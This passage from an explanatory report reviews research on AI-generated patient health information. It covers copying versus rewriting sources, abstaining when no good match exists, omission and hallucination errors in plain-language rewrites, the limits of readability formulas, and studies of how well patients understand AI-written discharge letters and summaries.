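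A page written for the general public doesn't account for a patient's personal circumstances. Birkun and Gautam set their search region to the United Kingdom, yet all three answers that told people to call for help gave the US number, 911. Advice to apply a tourniquet may be good for a trained first-aider but bad for a bystander. An accurate page about a drug may not mention the patient's pregnancy or other medicines, and the patient may not know that these matter.

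### When is it safe to copy, and when should a system return nothing?

A copied passage is reasonably safe if someone qualified has reviewed it recently, it answers the patient's question and suits that patient, and nothing elsewhere on the page changes its meaning. The simplest way to preserve meaning is to copy a whole section, with its heading and any warnings or exceptions, instead of the three best sentences. This makes the answer longer, but that is better than leaving out a "do not".

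A link to the original page also helps. Shah and Bender value search engines partly because users can examine a document directly and see who published it. But they caution that researchers would need to study how often people click through to check summaries written by language models. The same doubt applies to snippets, so a link can't make up for a misleading extract.

If a system has no suitable passage, it should be able to return nothing. The scoring rule from the previous section shows why. With 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for none and 3 lost for a wrong one, a system that is right 25% of the time and always answers would average

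$$0.25 \times 1 - 0.75 \times 3 = -2$$

points per question, so patients would be better off if it never answered. This is too harsh on passages that are obviously irrelevant, like the painkillers in reply to a question about posture, since they mostly waste the patient's time. It is about right for a reversed or truncated passage that looks like a good answer.

To abstain at the right times, the system needs a score that measures how good a match is in absolute terms. The combined score that Ben Abacha and Demner-Fushman used for ranking can't do this, because it divides each candidate's scores by the highest scores for that question. A passage that ranks first on both measures therefore gets 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, even if every candidate is a poor match. Their separate entailment test is more useful because it can reject every candidate. Developers could also set a minimum for the undivided scores,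 choosing it by testing on questions that the collection can't answer.

A system that returns no answer should still show the user a message, particularly in an emergency. In one configuration of *HandsOnAid*, a safety check replaces an unsafe or empty answer with a fixed message. For first aid, a sensible message would include an instruction to call the local emergency number, which most of the copied answers in Birkun and Gautam's study omitted. For less urgent questions, the system could report that it found no good match and suggest a pharmacist, a doctor or a librarian.

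## What errors appear when a correct source is rewritten in plain language?

A model that rewrites a passage in plain language can leave things out, add things or change the meaning. In most studies that counted these errors, omissions were the most common. They are also the hardest for a patient to notice, because everything left in the text can be true.

Difficult passages, such as the one that listed "hyperlipidemia" among the conditions linked to depression, seem like obvious candidates for rewriting in plain language. Because the model is given a correct source, it doesn't need to recall which drug treats which disease, and its errors are mainly failures to convey the source faithfully.

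### Insertions, deletions and substitutions

Devaraj, Sheffield and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Factuality in Text Simplification*, sorted the errors that simplification introduces into three types. An insertion adds information that isn't in the original, and a deletion leaves out information from the original. A substitution changes the meaning, as when a shelter with 100 cats and 200 dogs becomes a shelter with 200 of each.

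Each rewritten text gets a separate severity level for each type:

- Level 0 means no change or a trivial one.
- Level 1 means a real change that preserves the main idea.
- Level 2 means that the main idea is lost.
- Level −1 means that the text is gibberish.

The researchers compare insertions and deletions to failures of precision and recall, two standard measures in information retrieval:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{content in both texts}}{\text{content in the rewrite}} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{content in both texts}}{\text{content in the original}}$$

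Insertions lower precision and deletions lower recall. For example, a rewrite that kept only one sentence in ten, unchanged, would have perfect precision but very low recall.

Devaraj and colleagues count every nontrivial change as an "error", including changes a good editor would make, such as adding a definition of a medical term. A high error rate under this scheme therefore does not necessarily mean a high rate of harm.

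They also tried the scheme on a medical model from about the same time as CHARD, a BART model fine-tuned on reviews from the Cochrane Library. The library publishes systematic reviews of clinical trials, each with a technical abstract and a plain-language summary, and the model learned to turn paragraphs from the abstracts into paragraphs like those in the summaries. Of ten randomly chosen outputs, three had at least one level-2 error and five had more than one error.

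| Worst change in the paragraph | Insertions | Deletions | Substitutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, or trivial (level 0) | 5 | 0 | 8 |
| Real, but main idea kept (level 1) | 4 | 8 | 1 |
| Main idea lost (level 2) | 1 | 2 | 1 |

All ten rewritten paragraphs had lost information. One described trials in 1,300 people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a fatal nerve disease, as trials in 1,300 "patients". In another, the original reported no difference in operating time or complications between two kinds of surgery, but the rewrite reported "not enough evidence to determine if there was an important difference". A patient choosing between the operations could reasonably treat the two findings differently. The types of error can be hard to tell apart, and the paper lists the surgery example as an insertion in one place and a substitution in another.

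Ten paragraphs are too few to estimate an error rate, and the only annotator was a co-author in the final year of a linguistics degree. The result is mainly of historical interest, but later studies of much better models also found many omissions.

### Human writers add and drop information too

A fine-tuned model learns from original texts paired with human rewrites, so errors in those rewrites can affect its output. Devaraj and colleagues had crowdworkers apply the scheme to two standard collections of sentence pairs. One matches Wikipedia with Simple English Wikipedia, and the other, Newsela, comes from news stories that professional editors rewrote for different reading levels. The crowdworkers also labelled the outputs of models trained on the same data, including T5 and an earlier system called Access. The table shows the share of sentences with a level-1 or level-2 error.

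| Who rewrote the sentences | Insertion | Deletion | Substitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsela's editors | 31% | 84% | 5% |
| T5, on Newsela | 17% | 71% | 6% |
| Simple English Wikipedia's writers | 7% | 22% | 8% |
| T5, on Wikipedia | 2% | 18% | 2% |
| Access, on Wikipedia | 9% | 41% | 27% |

T5 deleted far more when trained on Newsela than on Wikipedia, and Newsela's editors had also deleted far more than the Wikipedia writers. Devaraj and colleagues conclude that models probably learn deletion from their training data. They attribute substitutions to the models themselves, because the models made more of them than the human writers did. This explanation fits Access but not T5. T5, which had far more pretraining, made about as many substitutions as Newsela's editors and fewer than the Wikipedia writers.

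The figures for Newsela are too high as a measure of what its readers lost. The editors rewrote whole articles and could move a fact into the next sentence, but annotators who see one sentence at a time count that as a deletion. A model trained on those separate sentences still learns from examples in which the fact is missing.

Plain-language summaries of medical text also omit and add content. *Multilingual Simplification of Medical Texts* (Joseph, Kazanas et al., 2023) matched the sentences of 101 Cochrane abstracts with those of their plain-language summaries. On average, 60% of an abstract's sentences had no counterpart in the summary, and 28% of a summary's sentences had no counterpart in the abstract. Most of the added sentences explained a concept or defined a term.

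These additions are good writing, but a model trained on them learns to add definitions that its source doesn't contain. It has to supply those definitions from memory, so it can make the same kinds of errors as in closed-book generation, even with a correct source.

### From GPT-3 to GPT-4

Large language models can rewrite a text without training on pairs of original and simplified texts. *Know Your Audience* (August, Lo and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-3 in 2022 to summarize ten scientific papers that had been popular on Reddit, only some of which were about health. GPT-3 produced 120 summaries, covering six short sections per paper at two reading levels. One of the researchers checked them and found hallucinations, or content that was not in the source, in 22.

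The paper describes 17 of these cases by type. Three added something true, nine added something false, and five reversed a finding. For example, one study found that time spent on video games did not lead to more aggressive behavior, but GPT-3 wrote that it could. In all, 14 of the 120 summaries (12%) contained incorrect information. Two automatic measures of faithfulness did not distinguish the summaries with hallucinations from the rest.

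The researchers later used a newer model, GPT-3.5, and found no factually incorrect summaries. They also changed the method, giving the model one sentence at a time and telling it to explain details instead of removing them, so the improvement may not be due entirely to the newer model.

*Generative Artificial Intelligence to Transform Inpatient Discharge Summaries to Patient-Friendly Language* (Zaretsky, Kim and colleagues, 2024) describes a test of GPT-4 on 50 real discharge summaries from NYU Langone Health in New York. Doctors write these summaries of a hospital stay mostly for other doctors. The team first spent six weeks refining a prompt that asked for a sixth-grade reading level. In the rewritten summaries, the average length fell from 1,520 words to 338 and the average reading level from grade 11 to grade 6.

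Two resident physicians compared each rewrite with the original, for a total of 100 reviews. In 54 reviews, the physician gave the top rating for accuracy. In the other 46, the physician reported an inaccuracy, which the researchers classified as an omission (24), a hallucination (4) or another error (18). Physicians saw a possible safety risk in 18 of the 100 reviews. Because each rewrite was reviewed twice, these concerns involve between 9 and 18 of the 50 patients.

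In one hallucination, the rewrite gave chest pain as the reason for coming to hospital, though the account of the hospital stay never mentioned it. An error in the "other" group was the phrase "water pills for heart problems", which could suggest heart failure to a patient who had only gone back to their usual medicines. Another rewrite left out nausea and vomiting as reasons for the admission, along with two findings from scans. The researchers had decided in advance to exclude diagnostic tests from the patient version, so the missing scan findings were not necessarily the model's error.

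Two physicians who read the same rewrite agreed 48% of the time on whether it deserved the top accuracy rating, about the 50% expected by chance. The exact error counts are therefore uncertain, but omissions outnumbered hallucinations six to one, and disagreement between reviewers probably doesn't explain so large a gap.

In *Evaluation of a large language model to simplify discharge summaries*, a later study with a similar design, 12 medical experts rated GPT-4o's rewrites of 20 cardiology discharge summaries. The model processed the documents either whole or one segment at a time, and the experts gave 60 ratings for each method.

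| Experts agreed that the rewrite was | Whole document | One segment at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 85% | 80% |
| Complete | 78% | 92% |
| Harmless | 83% | 88% |

The difference in correctness is three ratings out of 60 and could easily be chance. The gain in completeness is larger and makes sense, because a model working on one segment is less likely to skip it. In more than a tenth of the ratings for each method, though, the rater did not agree that the rewrite was harmless.

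### Would a radiologist send the summary without checking it?

*Evaluating large language models for lay summaries of radiology reports* (Tasneem, van der Pol and colleagues, September 2026) compared five models on 100 radiology reports. Two radiology fellows, with seven and eight years of experience, rated all 500 summaries without knowing which model wrote each one. The table shows how often they rated a summary accurate, averaged over the two fellows, and how often both agreed with two other statements about it.

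| Model | Accurate | Both: has all relevant information | Both: comfortable giving it to patients unsupervised | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 98% | 65% | 18% | 1,465 |
| GPT-4o mini | 96% | 62% | 29% | 1,191 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 95% | 78% | 71% | 568 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 93.5% | 81% | 70% | 694 |
| Llama 3.1 | 81% | 21% | 1% | 1,712 |

GPT-4 had the best accuracy, but fewer than a fifth of its summaries were ones that both fellows would have released without supervision. Much of that gap comes from the second fellow, whose typical answer about releasing the summaries was 3 on a five-point scale (neither agree nor disagree), while the first fellow's was 5. Their answers to this question were no more alike than expected by chance. The accuracy question had no neutral option, so the second fellow's doubts affected those results less.

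Even for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 29% of the summaries didn't get both fellows' approval for unsupervised release. The fellows may also have missed some errors. Two newer models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-oss-120b, judged the summaries too, and for each of the four better systems they marked as inaccurate 4 to 12 summaries that both fellows had accepted. The researchers didn't resolve these disagreements or assess whether the inaccuracies were dangerous. They generated the summaries in November 2024, and newer models have since replaced all five systems.

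The two Gemini models produced the shortest summaries and did best on relevant information, so a short summary is not necessarily incomplete. But the fellows judged completeness against the report's "impression", the brief conclusion in which a radiologist has already picked out what matters. Picking out what matters from a long hospital record or drug leaflet is harder for a model.

### Why omissions matter most for patients

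Take an invented leaflet for a painkiller: "Take two tablets up to four times a day. Do not take it with other medicines that contain acetaminophen, because too much can damage your liver." The Flesch–Kincaid formula, which several of these studies used, estimates the US school grade needed to read a text:

$$\text{grade} = 0.39 \times \frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} + 11.8 \times \frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}} - 15.59$$

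The leaflet has 26 words, two sentences and 39 syllables, which puts it at grade 7.2. If a model deletes the warning, the remaining 9 words and 10 syllables score at grade 1.0. This is a large improvement by the readability formula, and every remaining word is true. But without the warning, someone who also takes a cold remedy containing acetaminophen could damage their liver.

Warnings are especially vulnerable to being cut when a source is simplified. They tend to contain drug names, conditions and exceptions, which make sentences longer and harder to read. They also apply to only some readers, so they can look like minor details. A missing warning is harder for a patient to notice than a false statement that conflicts with what their doctor told them.

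Zaretsky and colleagues suspected that their own prompt had caused many of the omissions, because they had tuned it for readability and limited the patient version to one page. They worried more about hallucinations than omissions, because patients also receive the original discharge summary, which still contains whatever the rewrite leaves out. The original gives patients only limited protection, because those who most need the plain version are the least likely to search a document four times as long for something they don't know is missing. The argument also doesn't apply to a chatbot that shows a patient only the rewritten answer.

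Software also has difficulty detecting omissions. A checker can find hallucinations by comparing each claim in the rewrite with the source. As Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) point out in *OmitEHR*, an omission leaves no claim to check, so the checker must first decide which facts in the source were important. It can't count every missing fact as an error, because a rewrite of a long record is supposed to leave most of it out.

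Their system learned from 5,000 hospital stays to predict which sentences from the notes doctors had included in their own summaries. For a new patient, it selects the 100 sentences that a doctor would be most likely to include. A language model then checks whether the new summary covers each one, and the system flags those that are missing. The researchers tested it on 25 summaries by Gemini 2.5 Pro and showed two clinicians the ten most important flagged sentences for each. At least one clinician confirmed an average of 5.6 of the ten per summary as meaningful omissions.

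Those summaries were for doctors. A version for patients would need different training data, because doctors writing for each other leave out what a colleague already knows, such as that cold remedies can contain acetaminophen.

Other research on text for clinicians mostly points the same way:

- Ten physicians gave feedback on 147 AI summaries of patients' charts for *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*. By Lin and colleagues' count, they reported 46 omissions and 5 hallucinations.
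- When GPT-4 revised clinical guidelines for *Improving the Understandability of Clinical Guidelines*, the gains in readability were small and most of the unintended changes were omissions.
- Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, studied 100 emergency visits and found a much smaller gap. Lin and colleagues cite omissions in 47% of GPT-4's summaries and hallucinations in 42%.

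Counting omissions also doesn't measure how serious the rarer errors are. One of the chart summaries described a patient's aortic stenosis, a narrowed heart valve, as "severe" when the record had "moderate". This one-word change could lead a doctor toward the wrong treatment. The researchers called it a hallucination, though in Devaraj and colleagues' scheme it would be a substitution.

Telling the model to keep everything is meant to prevent omissions, but it makes the text longer. August and colleagues counted how many facts from the original remained in each version of their summaries.

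| Simplest version | Facts kept | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Expert science writer | 48% | 359 words |
| GPT-3, free to cut | 42% | 259 words |
| GPT-3.5, told to explain every detail | 98% | 1,005 words |

The original extracts averaged 483 words, and keeping nearly every fact in plain language roughly doubled that length. The professional writer, who was not instructed to keep every fact, dropped about half of them. Writing plainly involves leaving some facts out, so someone has to specify what a medical text must keep, such as doses, limits, warnings and when to get help.

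### When the model adds an explanation

A rewrite often needs information that the source lacks. A radiology report doesn't explain what a pleural effusion is, because doctors already know. One solution is to look up the difficult terms and give the model their definitions.

Evgin, Karadeniz and Yıldız (2026), in *Improving Health Literacy through Lay Summarization of Radiological Reports*, tested this in September 2026 with two small models and 5,000 reports. In one condition, software first picked out medically important terms, such as body parts and findings, to guide the model. In a second, the model received the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on each difficult term. A third condition combined the two. The table shows the results for the better model, a fine-tuned biomedical version of BART. For the claim score, a program splits each summary into separate claims and checks each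 one against the report. Higher scores are better.

| Method | Reading grade | Claim score |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning alone | 7.3 | 0.66 |
| With key terms | 6.1 | 0.63 |
| With Wikipedia definitions | 6.3 | 0.41 |
| With both | 5.9 | 0.29 |

Picking out the key terms made the summaries easier to read with little loss of faithfulness. Adding definitions also made them easier to read, but the claim score fell sharply. The researchers found examples where the software had retrieved a Wikipedia article about a different thing with the same name. They had told the model to ignore unrelated definitions, but some unrelated material still got into the summaries.

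The claim score probably exaggerates the damage, because it falls with any statement that the report doesn't support. Even a correct explanation of pleural effusion would lower the score, as would a definition of the wrong thing. On another automatic measure, the combined method was about as faithful as fine-tuning alone. No doctor or patient rated the summaries, and the reference summaries used for training and scoring were machine-generated. The study therefore shows that looking up definitions can introduce errors, but not how often patients would receive a false definition.

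### When the generated version was rated more accurate

The studies so far compared rewrites with their sources, but the practical alternative to a model is often a busy person without training in plain writing. *Using ChatGPT-4 for Lay Summarization in Prostate Cancer Research* (Rinderknecht, Engelmann and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4's lay summaries with those that the journal *Cancers* requires authors to supply with each article. The researchers took 204 prostate cancer articles from 2024 and had GPT-4 summarize each one from its title, abstract and keywords. One prompt followed the journal's instructions, and an extended one also asked for a sixth-grade reading level and the highest possible readability score.

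Two experts rated every summary for accuracy from 1 to 5 without knowing who or what had written it. A score below 4 meant the summary had at least minor inaccuracies or omissions.

| Summary | At least one rating below 4 | Both ratings below 4 | Median reading grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article's own authors | 25 (12%) | 12 (6%) | 16 |
| GPT-4, journal's instructions | 4 (2%) | 1 (0.5%) | 14 |
| GPT-4, extended prompt | 2 (1%) | 1 (0.5%) | 12 |

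GPT-4's text was more accurate and more readable than the human authors' text, whereas CHARD's T5-large was less accurate than human writers. Asking for more readable text didn't measurably reduce accuracy, which suggests that the two don't always conflict.

The comparison favored GPT-4 because raters measured accuracy by agreement with the abstract and keywords, which were almost everything GPT-4 had to work from. The authors knew the whole study, so they could have lost points for including something true that wasn't in the abstract, or for leaving out a result to explain why the research mattered. Their summaries were also shorter, with a median of 117 words against 139 for GPT-4's, and missing information lowered the score. The result is strong evidence that GPT-4 summarized short abstracts faithfully, but weaker evidence that the authors made medical mistakes about their own work.

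Abstracts were also easier to rewrite than discharge summaries, because they are already summaries, so the model had to cut much less, and they described research instead of telling a patient what to take. Even so, GPT-4's most readable versions were at grade 12, six grades above the level requested in the prompt. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* tested a model on the harder task of summarizing hospital records. Blinded clinicians at a Dutch hospital compared 292 pairs of summaries written for other doctors, and rated the model's versions about as correct as the physicians' but less complete.

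## Does more readable text help patients understand?

Whether more readable text helps patients understand depends on what it replaces. In several tests, people understood more of a hospital discharge letter after GPT-4 had rewritten it in plain language. But people who read GPT-4's summaries of medical research answered fewer questions correctly than people who read human-written summaries, even though GPT-4's text scored as easier on standard readability formulas.

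### How the formulas work

Rudolf Flesch, an advocate of plain English, devised the Flesch Reading Ease score, which usually falls between 0 (very hard) and 100 (very easy):

$$\text{reading ease} = 206.835 - 1.015 \times \frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} - 84.6 \times \frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}}$$

The Flesch–Kincaid grade, used to rate the painkiller leaflet, combines the same two measurements with different weights. A team led by J. Peter Kincaid developed it for the US Navy in 1975.

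One of CHARD's test items asks why regular exercise helps treat rheumatoid arthritis. T5-large's explanation was "exercise can help reduce inflammation and improve blood flow to the joints". The text copied from Google describes exercise as a key treatment for reducing disability. It adds that exercise can boost strength and flexibility, that stronger muscles support the joints better, and that flexibility helps the joints work. These are the counts without the template's opening words:

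| | Copied passage | T5-large |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 3 | 1 |
| Words | 45 | 12 |
| Syllables | 85 | 19 |
| Reading ease | 31.8 | 60.7 |
| Grade | 12.5 | 7.8 |

For the copied passage, the two calculations are

$$206.835 - 1.015 \times \frac{45}{3} - 84.6 \times \frac{85}{45} = 31.8$$

$$0.39 \times \frac{45}{3} + 11.8 \times \frac{85}{45} - 15.59 = 12.5$$

Most of the gap between the texts comes from long words. "Flexibility" (five syllables) and "rheumatoid arthritis" (six) each appear twice in the copied passage. Replacing "rheumatoid arthritis" with "the disease" both times would lower the passage's grade to 11.0, but it wouldn't make the passage easier for a patient who already knows the name of their disease.

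Scores for such short texts can also change a lot when a few words are added. CHARD's judges saw each explanation after an opening like "A person with rheumatoid has a regular exercise treatment because". Adding those ten words to both texts raises the copied passage to grade 13.9 and T5-large's explanation to 13.4, which shrinks the gap from almost five grades to half a grade. The opening nearly doubles the length of T5-large's only sentence but lengthens just one of the copied passage's three sentences.

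### What the formulas miss

Medical jargon often consists of short words. The invented sentence "The stent in your vein graft has a clot" has nine one-syllable words and scores below grade 0, but many patients won't know what a stent or a graft is. *What's Going On With Me* (2025), a study of GPT-4's discharge letters, also criticizes Flesch's formula for ignoring medical terms and how much medical knowledge a reader needs.

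Removing the reasons from a text can improve its score, just as removing the warning did for the painkiller leaflet. The copied passage begins "Exercise is one of the key treatments", which scores grade 4.0 by itself but explains nothing. A false statement changes the score only if it changes the length of the words or sentences. If T5-large had written that exercise can help "increase" inflammation instead of "reduce" it, the meaning would be reversed but both scores would be identical, because the two words have the same number of syllables.

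Leaving things out could also win an explanation more of CHARD's human votes, because Feng and colleagues counted brevity toward readability. T5-large's explanation of exercise is about a quarter as long as the copied one, so a judge could reasonably have called it more readable even though it doesn't mention strength, flexibility or disability.

Readability formulas can also give conflicting results about which text is easier. *An Architectural Advantage of the Instruction-Tuned LLM in Containing the Readability-Accuracy Tension* (Githinji, Melliou and colleagues, 2025) compared plain-language versions of biomedical abstracts written by two mid-sized models with versions written by human experts.

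| Formula | Human experts | Mistral-Small 3 | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flesch Reading Ease (higher is easier) | 39.8 | 42.1 | 43.6 |
| Flesch–Kincaid grade | 12.7 | 11.8 | 11.5 |
| Dale–Chall grade | 9.4 | 12.3 | 12.4 |

The Dale–Chall formula checks each word against a list of 3,000 that US fourth-graders find easy. By this measure, the experts' versions were about three grades easier than the models', but both Flesch formulas rated the models' versions, which had shorter sentences, as easier. No patients read the texts in the study, so it can't show which formula better matched how easy they were for patients to understand.

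*Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve the Readability* (Miftaroski, Zowalla and colleagues, 2026) shows the same disagreement in a test of four chatbots that simplified 60 German health pages. The prompt told them not to reduce the content, but ChatGPT-3.5 cut the first page from 950 words to 242. A German version of Flesch's formula rated the shortened page slightly easier than the original (46.2 against 43.9), while a formula from Vienna rated it slightly harder (grade 9.8 against 9.4). Neither score shows that about three-quarters of the words were removed.

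### Did people understand the research summaries?

In *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?*, Guo, Sohn and colleagues (2025) tested whether readers understood a text by asking them questions about it. They chose 50 biomedical abstracts that already had plain-language summaries written by people. GPT-4 then wrote six more summaries of each abstract, following different instructions, such as to be simple or to be faithful.

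The researchers recruited 150 people without medical training through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants read a summary, answered three multiple-choice questions about the study's motivation, methods and results, and, once the summary had disappeared, wrote down what they remembered. They also rated the summary from 1 to 5 on five qualities.

Readers rated GPT-4's summaries about the same as the human ones. None of its six versions scored significantly higher than the human text on any quality, and only one scored significantly lower, for its background information. The summaries that GPT-4 had written to be simple got the lowest ratings for simplicity.

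People answered the multiple-choice questions significantly more accurately after reading the human-written summaries than after reading the GPT-4 versions, but the amount they remembered didn't differ significantly. Yet three readability formulas, including Flesch–Kincaid, had scored every GPT-4 version as easier to read.

The cause of the difference in comprehension is unclear. The human summaries were the shortest, so their main points may have been easier to find. A language model, Llama 3, drafted the questions, and the paper does not make clear which text the model used. If it used the human summaries, the questions would have favored those summaries. The main comparison also included people who had failed an attention check, although the researchers report a similar overall pattern in a stricter subset of 459 responses.

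### Did people understand the discharge letters?

The results for discharge letters are much better for GPT-4, probably because the original letters weren't meant for the public, unlike the human summaries in Guo and colleagues' study.

In *Comprehension of an artificial intelligence-generated discharge letter versus a traditional discharge letter*, Bert, Rosset and colleagues (2026) gave people either a fictional Italian discharge letter or GPT-4's rewrite of it. Among 341 adults recruited online, the median comprehension score was 4 out of 5 for the rewrite and 2 for the original. Among 791 medical and nursing students, who read a longer letter, the medians were 4 and 3 out of 6. The difference was largest among the online adults without a healthcare background, whose median was 3.5 for the rewrite and 1 for the original.

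This improvement does not show up on the Gulpease index, an Italian readability formula that also depends on the length of words and sentences. The online adults' letter scored 49.9 before the rewrite and 48.6 after it, which means the index rated the rewrite as very slightly harder to read. The researchers had also asked GPT-4 for clearer organization and explicit explanations, which the index does not measure.

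Bert and colleagues assigned people to a version by whether their age was odd or even. This isn't truly random, but it is unlikely to explain such a large difference. A more serious limitation is that each group read about only one invented case. The rewrite also didn't significantly help people find the date of their follow-up appointment, one of the most practical facts in a discharge letter.

In *Impact of GPT-4–Generated Discharge Letters on Patients' Medical Comprehension*, Holderried, Sonanini and colleagues (2026) tested 48 trained patient actors on letters about high blood pressure, type 2 diabetes or diabetic kidney disease. For each case, four physicians had listed 24 facts that a patient would need after leaving hospital. Each actor read the standard letter and GPT-4's version in random order and answered open questions in their own words, with the letter still available.

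| | GPT-4's letter | Standard letter |
|---|---|---|
| Facts fully reported | 45.7% | 38.5% |
| Facts partly reported | 30.0% | 26.7% |
| Facts not reported | 24.3% | 34.8% |
| Medication facts fully reported | 66.9% | 50.8% |

The improvement was greatest for medication, where GPT-4 stated the changes and the purpose of each drug in plain language. It was small for preventing complications, where the share of facts fully reported rose only from 26.7% to 29.9%. Even with the easier letter, the actors, mostly well-educated people who weren't ill, missed about a quarter of what the physicians thought they needed to know.

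These figures also leave out GPT-4's own omissions. Its letters lacked 5 of the 72 facts, so the researchers excluded those facts from the results for both versions. That removed 79 of the 1,152 possible answers (48 actors times 24 facts) for each version.

Putting those answers back gives a rough correction, which isn't in the paper. If the actors could report none of the missing facts from GPT-4's letter, but would have fully reported 38.5% of them from the standard letter, the same share as for the other facts, GPT-4's lead falls from 7.2 percentage points to 4.0. If they would have reported all of them from the standard letter, the two are practically level, at 42.5% for GPT-4's letter and 42.7% for the standard one. The true lead is probably closer to 4.0 points. Either way, a test that excludes omitted facts will overstate how much a rewrite helps.

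A larger study by Kumar and colleagues, published in NEJM AI in 2025, also found a benefit from GPT-4. According to 2 Minute Medicine's *Large language models (LLMs) substantially improved patient comprehension of discharge summaries*, 1,039 adults each read two original notes and two that GPT-4 had translated into plain language. The translations improved their scores on multiple-choice questions and how well they felt they understood the notes. The researchers chose prompts that produced the most readable and comprehensive translations, so a hospital that chose its prompts less carefully might see a smaller benefit.

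### Do readers know when they have understood?

Asking patients whether a text is clear is much easier than testing whether they understand it. In *Patients Prefer Human Empathy, but Not Always Human Wording*, Samardzic, Curkovic and colleagues (2025) asked 129 patients in a Croatian emergency eye clinic to rate the clarity of a doctor's discharge text and one GPT-5 wrote from the same facts. The patients didn't know which was which. Both texts averaged 4.40 out of 5 for clarity. Patients rated the doctor's text as more empathetic (4.30 against 3.97), but they were almost evenly split on which they preferred overall.

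The researchers put both texts into the same template, with headings and bullet points. This made the comparison of wording fairer, but may also have made the doctors' texts clearer than usual. The patients rated the two texts equally clear but took no comprehension test, so they may not have understood them equally well.

In *ReLay*, Chan, Han and colleagues (2026) collected ratings and test scores from 50 people without medical training. Participants first read three summaries of medical evidence by human experts. For three other topics, they asked a chatbot running GPT-5.2 at least three questions, and it then wrote them a personalized summary. Their average comprehension score rose from 9.03 with the expert summaries to 9.83 with the personalized ones, which they also rated higher on all nine qualities in the survey.

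The improvement can't be credited to the wording alone, because participants discussed the topic with the chatbot before reading its summary, and everyone did the personalized part last, after practicing on the expert-written texts. Thirteen of the 50 participants scored lower with the personalized summaries, most by only one point.

People who gave higher ratings did not score higher on the test, with all correlations between −0.08 and 0.08. Guo and colleagues, by contrast, found that higher ratings went with slightly better comprehension. In their stricter subset, people whose ratings were one standard deviation higher answered about 4 or 5 percentage points more questions correctly. The two results are compatible, because a study of 50 people could easily miss such a weak relationship. Both suggest that a patient's rating is a poor measure of what that patient has understood.

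Readers' confidence may be an even less reliable sign of understanding. In Guo and colleagues' study, only 21% of the participants who called themselves experts on a topic answered all three questions correctly, compared with 53% of those who had never encountered it. The self-described experts also tended to spend less time on the task.

### Is there a trade-off between quality and readability?

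*Retrieval-Augmented Generation Versus GPT-4o for Patient-Facing Gynecological Cancer Information* (Pearson, Reyburn and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct measurement. GPT-4o answered 17 common questions twice, once from its training alone and once with passages from two UK cancer charities, Macmillan Cancer Support and The Eve Appeal. Seven specialist nurses rated eight of the pairs without knowing which answers used the passages. The researchers measured length and readability for all 17 pairs.

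| | With retrieval | Without retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality (out of 30) | 24.2 | 21.5 |
| Sources and references (out of 5) | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| Accuracy (out of 5) | 4.1 | 4.0 |
| Reading ease | 67.9 | 75.2 |
| Average length in words | 371 | 309 |

Retrieval made the answers better overall but harder to read. The paper reports a drop of 8.2 points in reading ease, although the two averages it gives differ by 7.3. Adding one syllable to every ten words would cause a drop of about that size. The difference in Flesch–Kincaid grade (7.2 against 6.2) was not statistically significant, and both averages were below the eighth-grade level that Miftaroski and colleagues give as the recommended target.

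About four-fifths of the gain in quality came from the item on sources and references. The differences in accuracy, clarity and completeness were small enough to be due to chance. So the study shows that answers with better sources were longer and scored as harder to read, but not that accurate answers have to be hard to read. It also can't show whether patients would have understood the better-sourced answers less well, because no patients took part.

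Some of the apparent conflict between readability and accuracy comes from how researchers measure accuracy. As with the radiology summaries, a strict check for faithfulness penalizes even a correct definition if the source lacks it. *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries* (2026) reports a hallucination rate of 40.6% in plain-language summaries written by human experts and 9.6% in scientific summaries written by language models. The comparison is rough because the two sets came from different collections, but the researchers suggest that the experts' rate was high partly because they added context to help lay readers. Guo and colleagues' participants also seem to have needed such context, as those who thought a summary gave the necessary background tended to answer more questions correctly.

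Chan and colleagues' automatic tests have a similar problem. When they gave GPT-5.2 a reader's profile, its summaries covered more of that reader's questions (the score rose from 0.43 to 0.56). But faithfulness to the source fell from 0.98 to 0.95, and the score for whether outside research supported the added explanations fell from 0.64 to 0.51. A checker compared each explanation with only five passages from PubMed, a database of medical research. A correct account of what kidneys do could fail that test if none of the five passages mentioned it. Still, the model was adding more statements the checker couldn't support, and some of them may have been false.

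Githinji and colleagues found only weak correlations between readability and accuracy scores, from 0.2 to 0.4 in absolute value for Mistral and from −0.2 to 0.1 for Qwen. If easier text were always less accurate, the two scores would move in opposite directions. However, the results are only weak evidence against a general trade-off, because the accuracy scores, like CHARD's automatic ones, mostly measured how closely one text resembled another.

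Simplifying a text involves a trade-off when it removes something the patient needs. A strict length limit can force a writer to choose between a warning and an explanation, and a simpler word may be less precise than the medical term. There is also a trade-off when a model has to add facts from memory to explain a term. But using a shorter sentence with the same facts, or a plain word with the same meaning, involves no trade-off, even if the text then scores lower for similarity to the source.

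Researchers can separate these cases by listing the facts a patient needs from the original text before anyone rewrites it, then testing readers on all of them. If the new version omits a fact, the test should count that fact as missed.

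## Can an answer stay tied to its source and still read easily?

An answer made of quotations can be easy to read if the source was written for patients, though it tends to be long. Shortening it makes it more useful to most readers, but also makes it slower to check and gives the model more chances to write something the source doesn't support.

### Five points between copying and free writing

*The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin, 2024) defines five ways an answer can relate to its sources. It splits the answer into units, usually sentences. In the table, $u$ is one unit and $Q$ is the set of source quotes cited for it. $Q \Rightarrow u$ means that the unit conveys no more than the quotes do, and $Q \Leftrightarrow u$ means that the two convey the same information.

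| Point | Condition | What the system may do |
|---|---|---|
| Extractive | $u = q$, where $q$ is the only quote in $Q$ | Show a passage as it stands |
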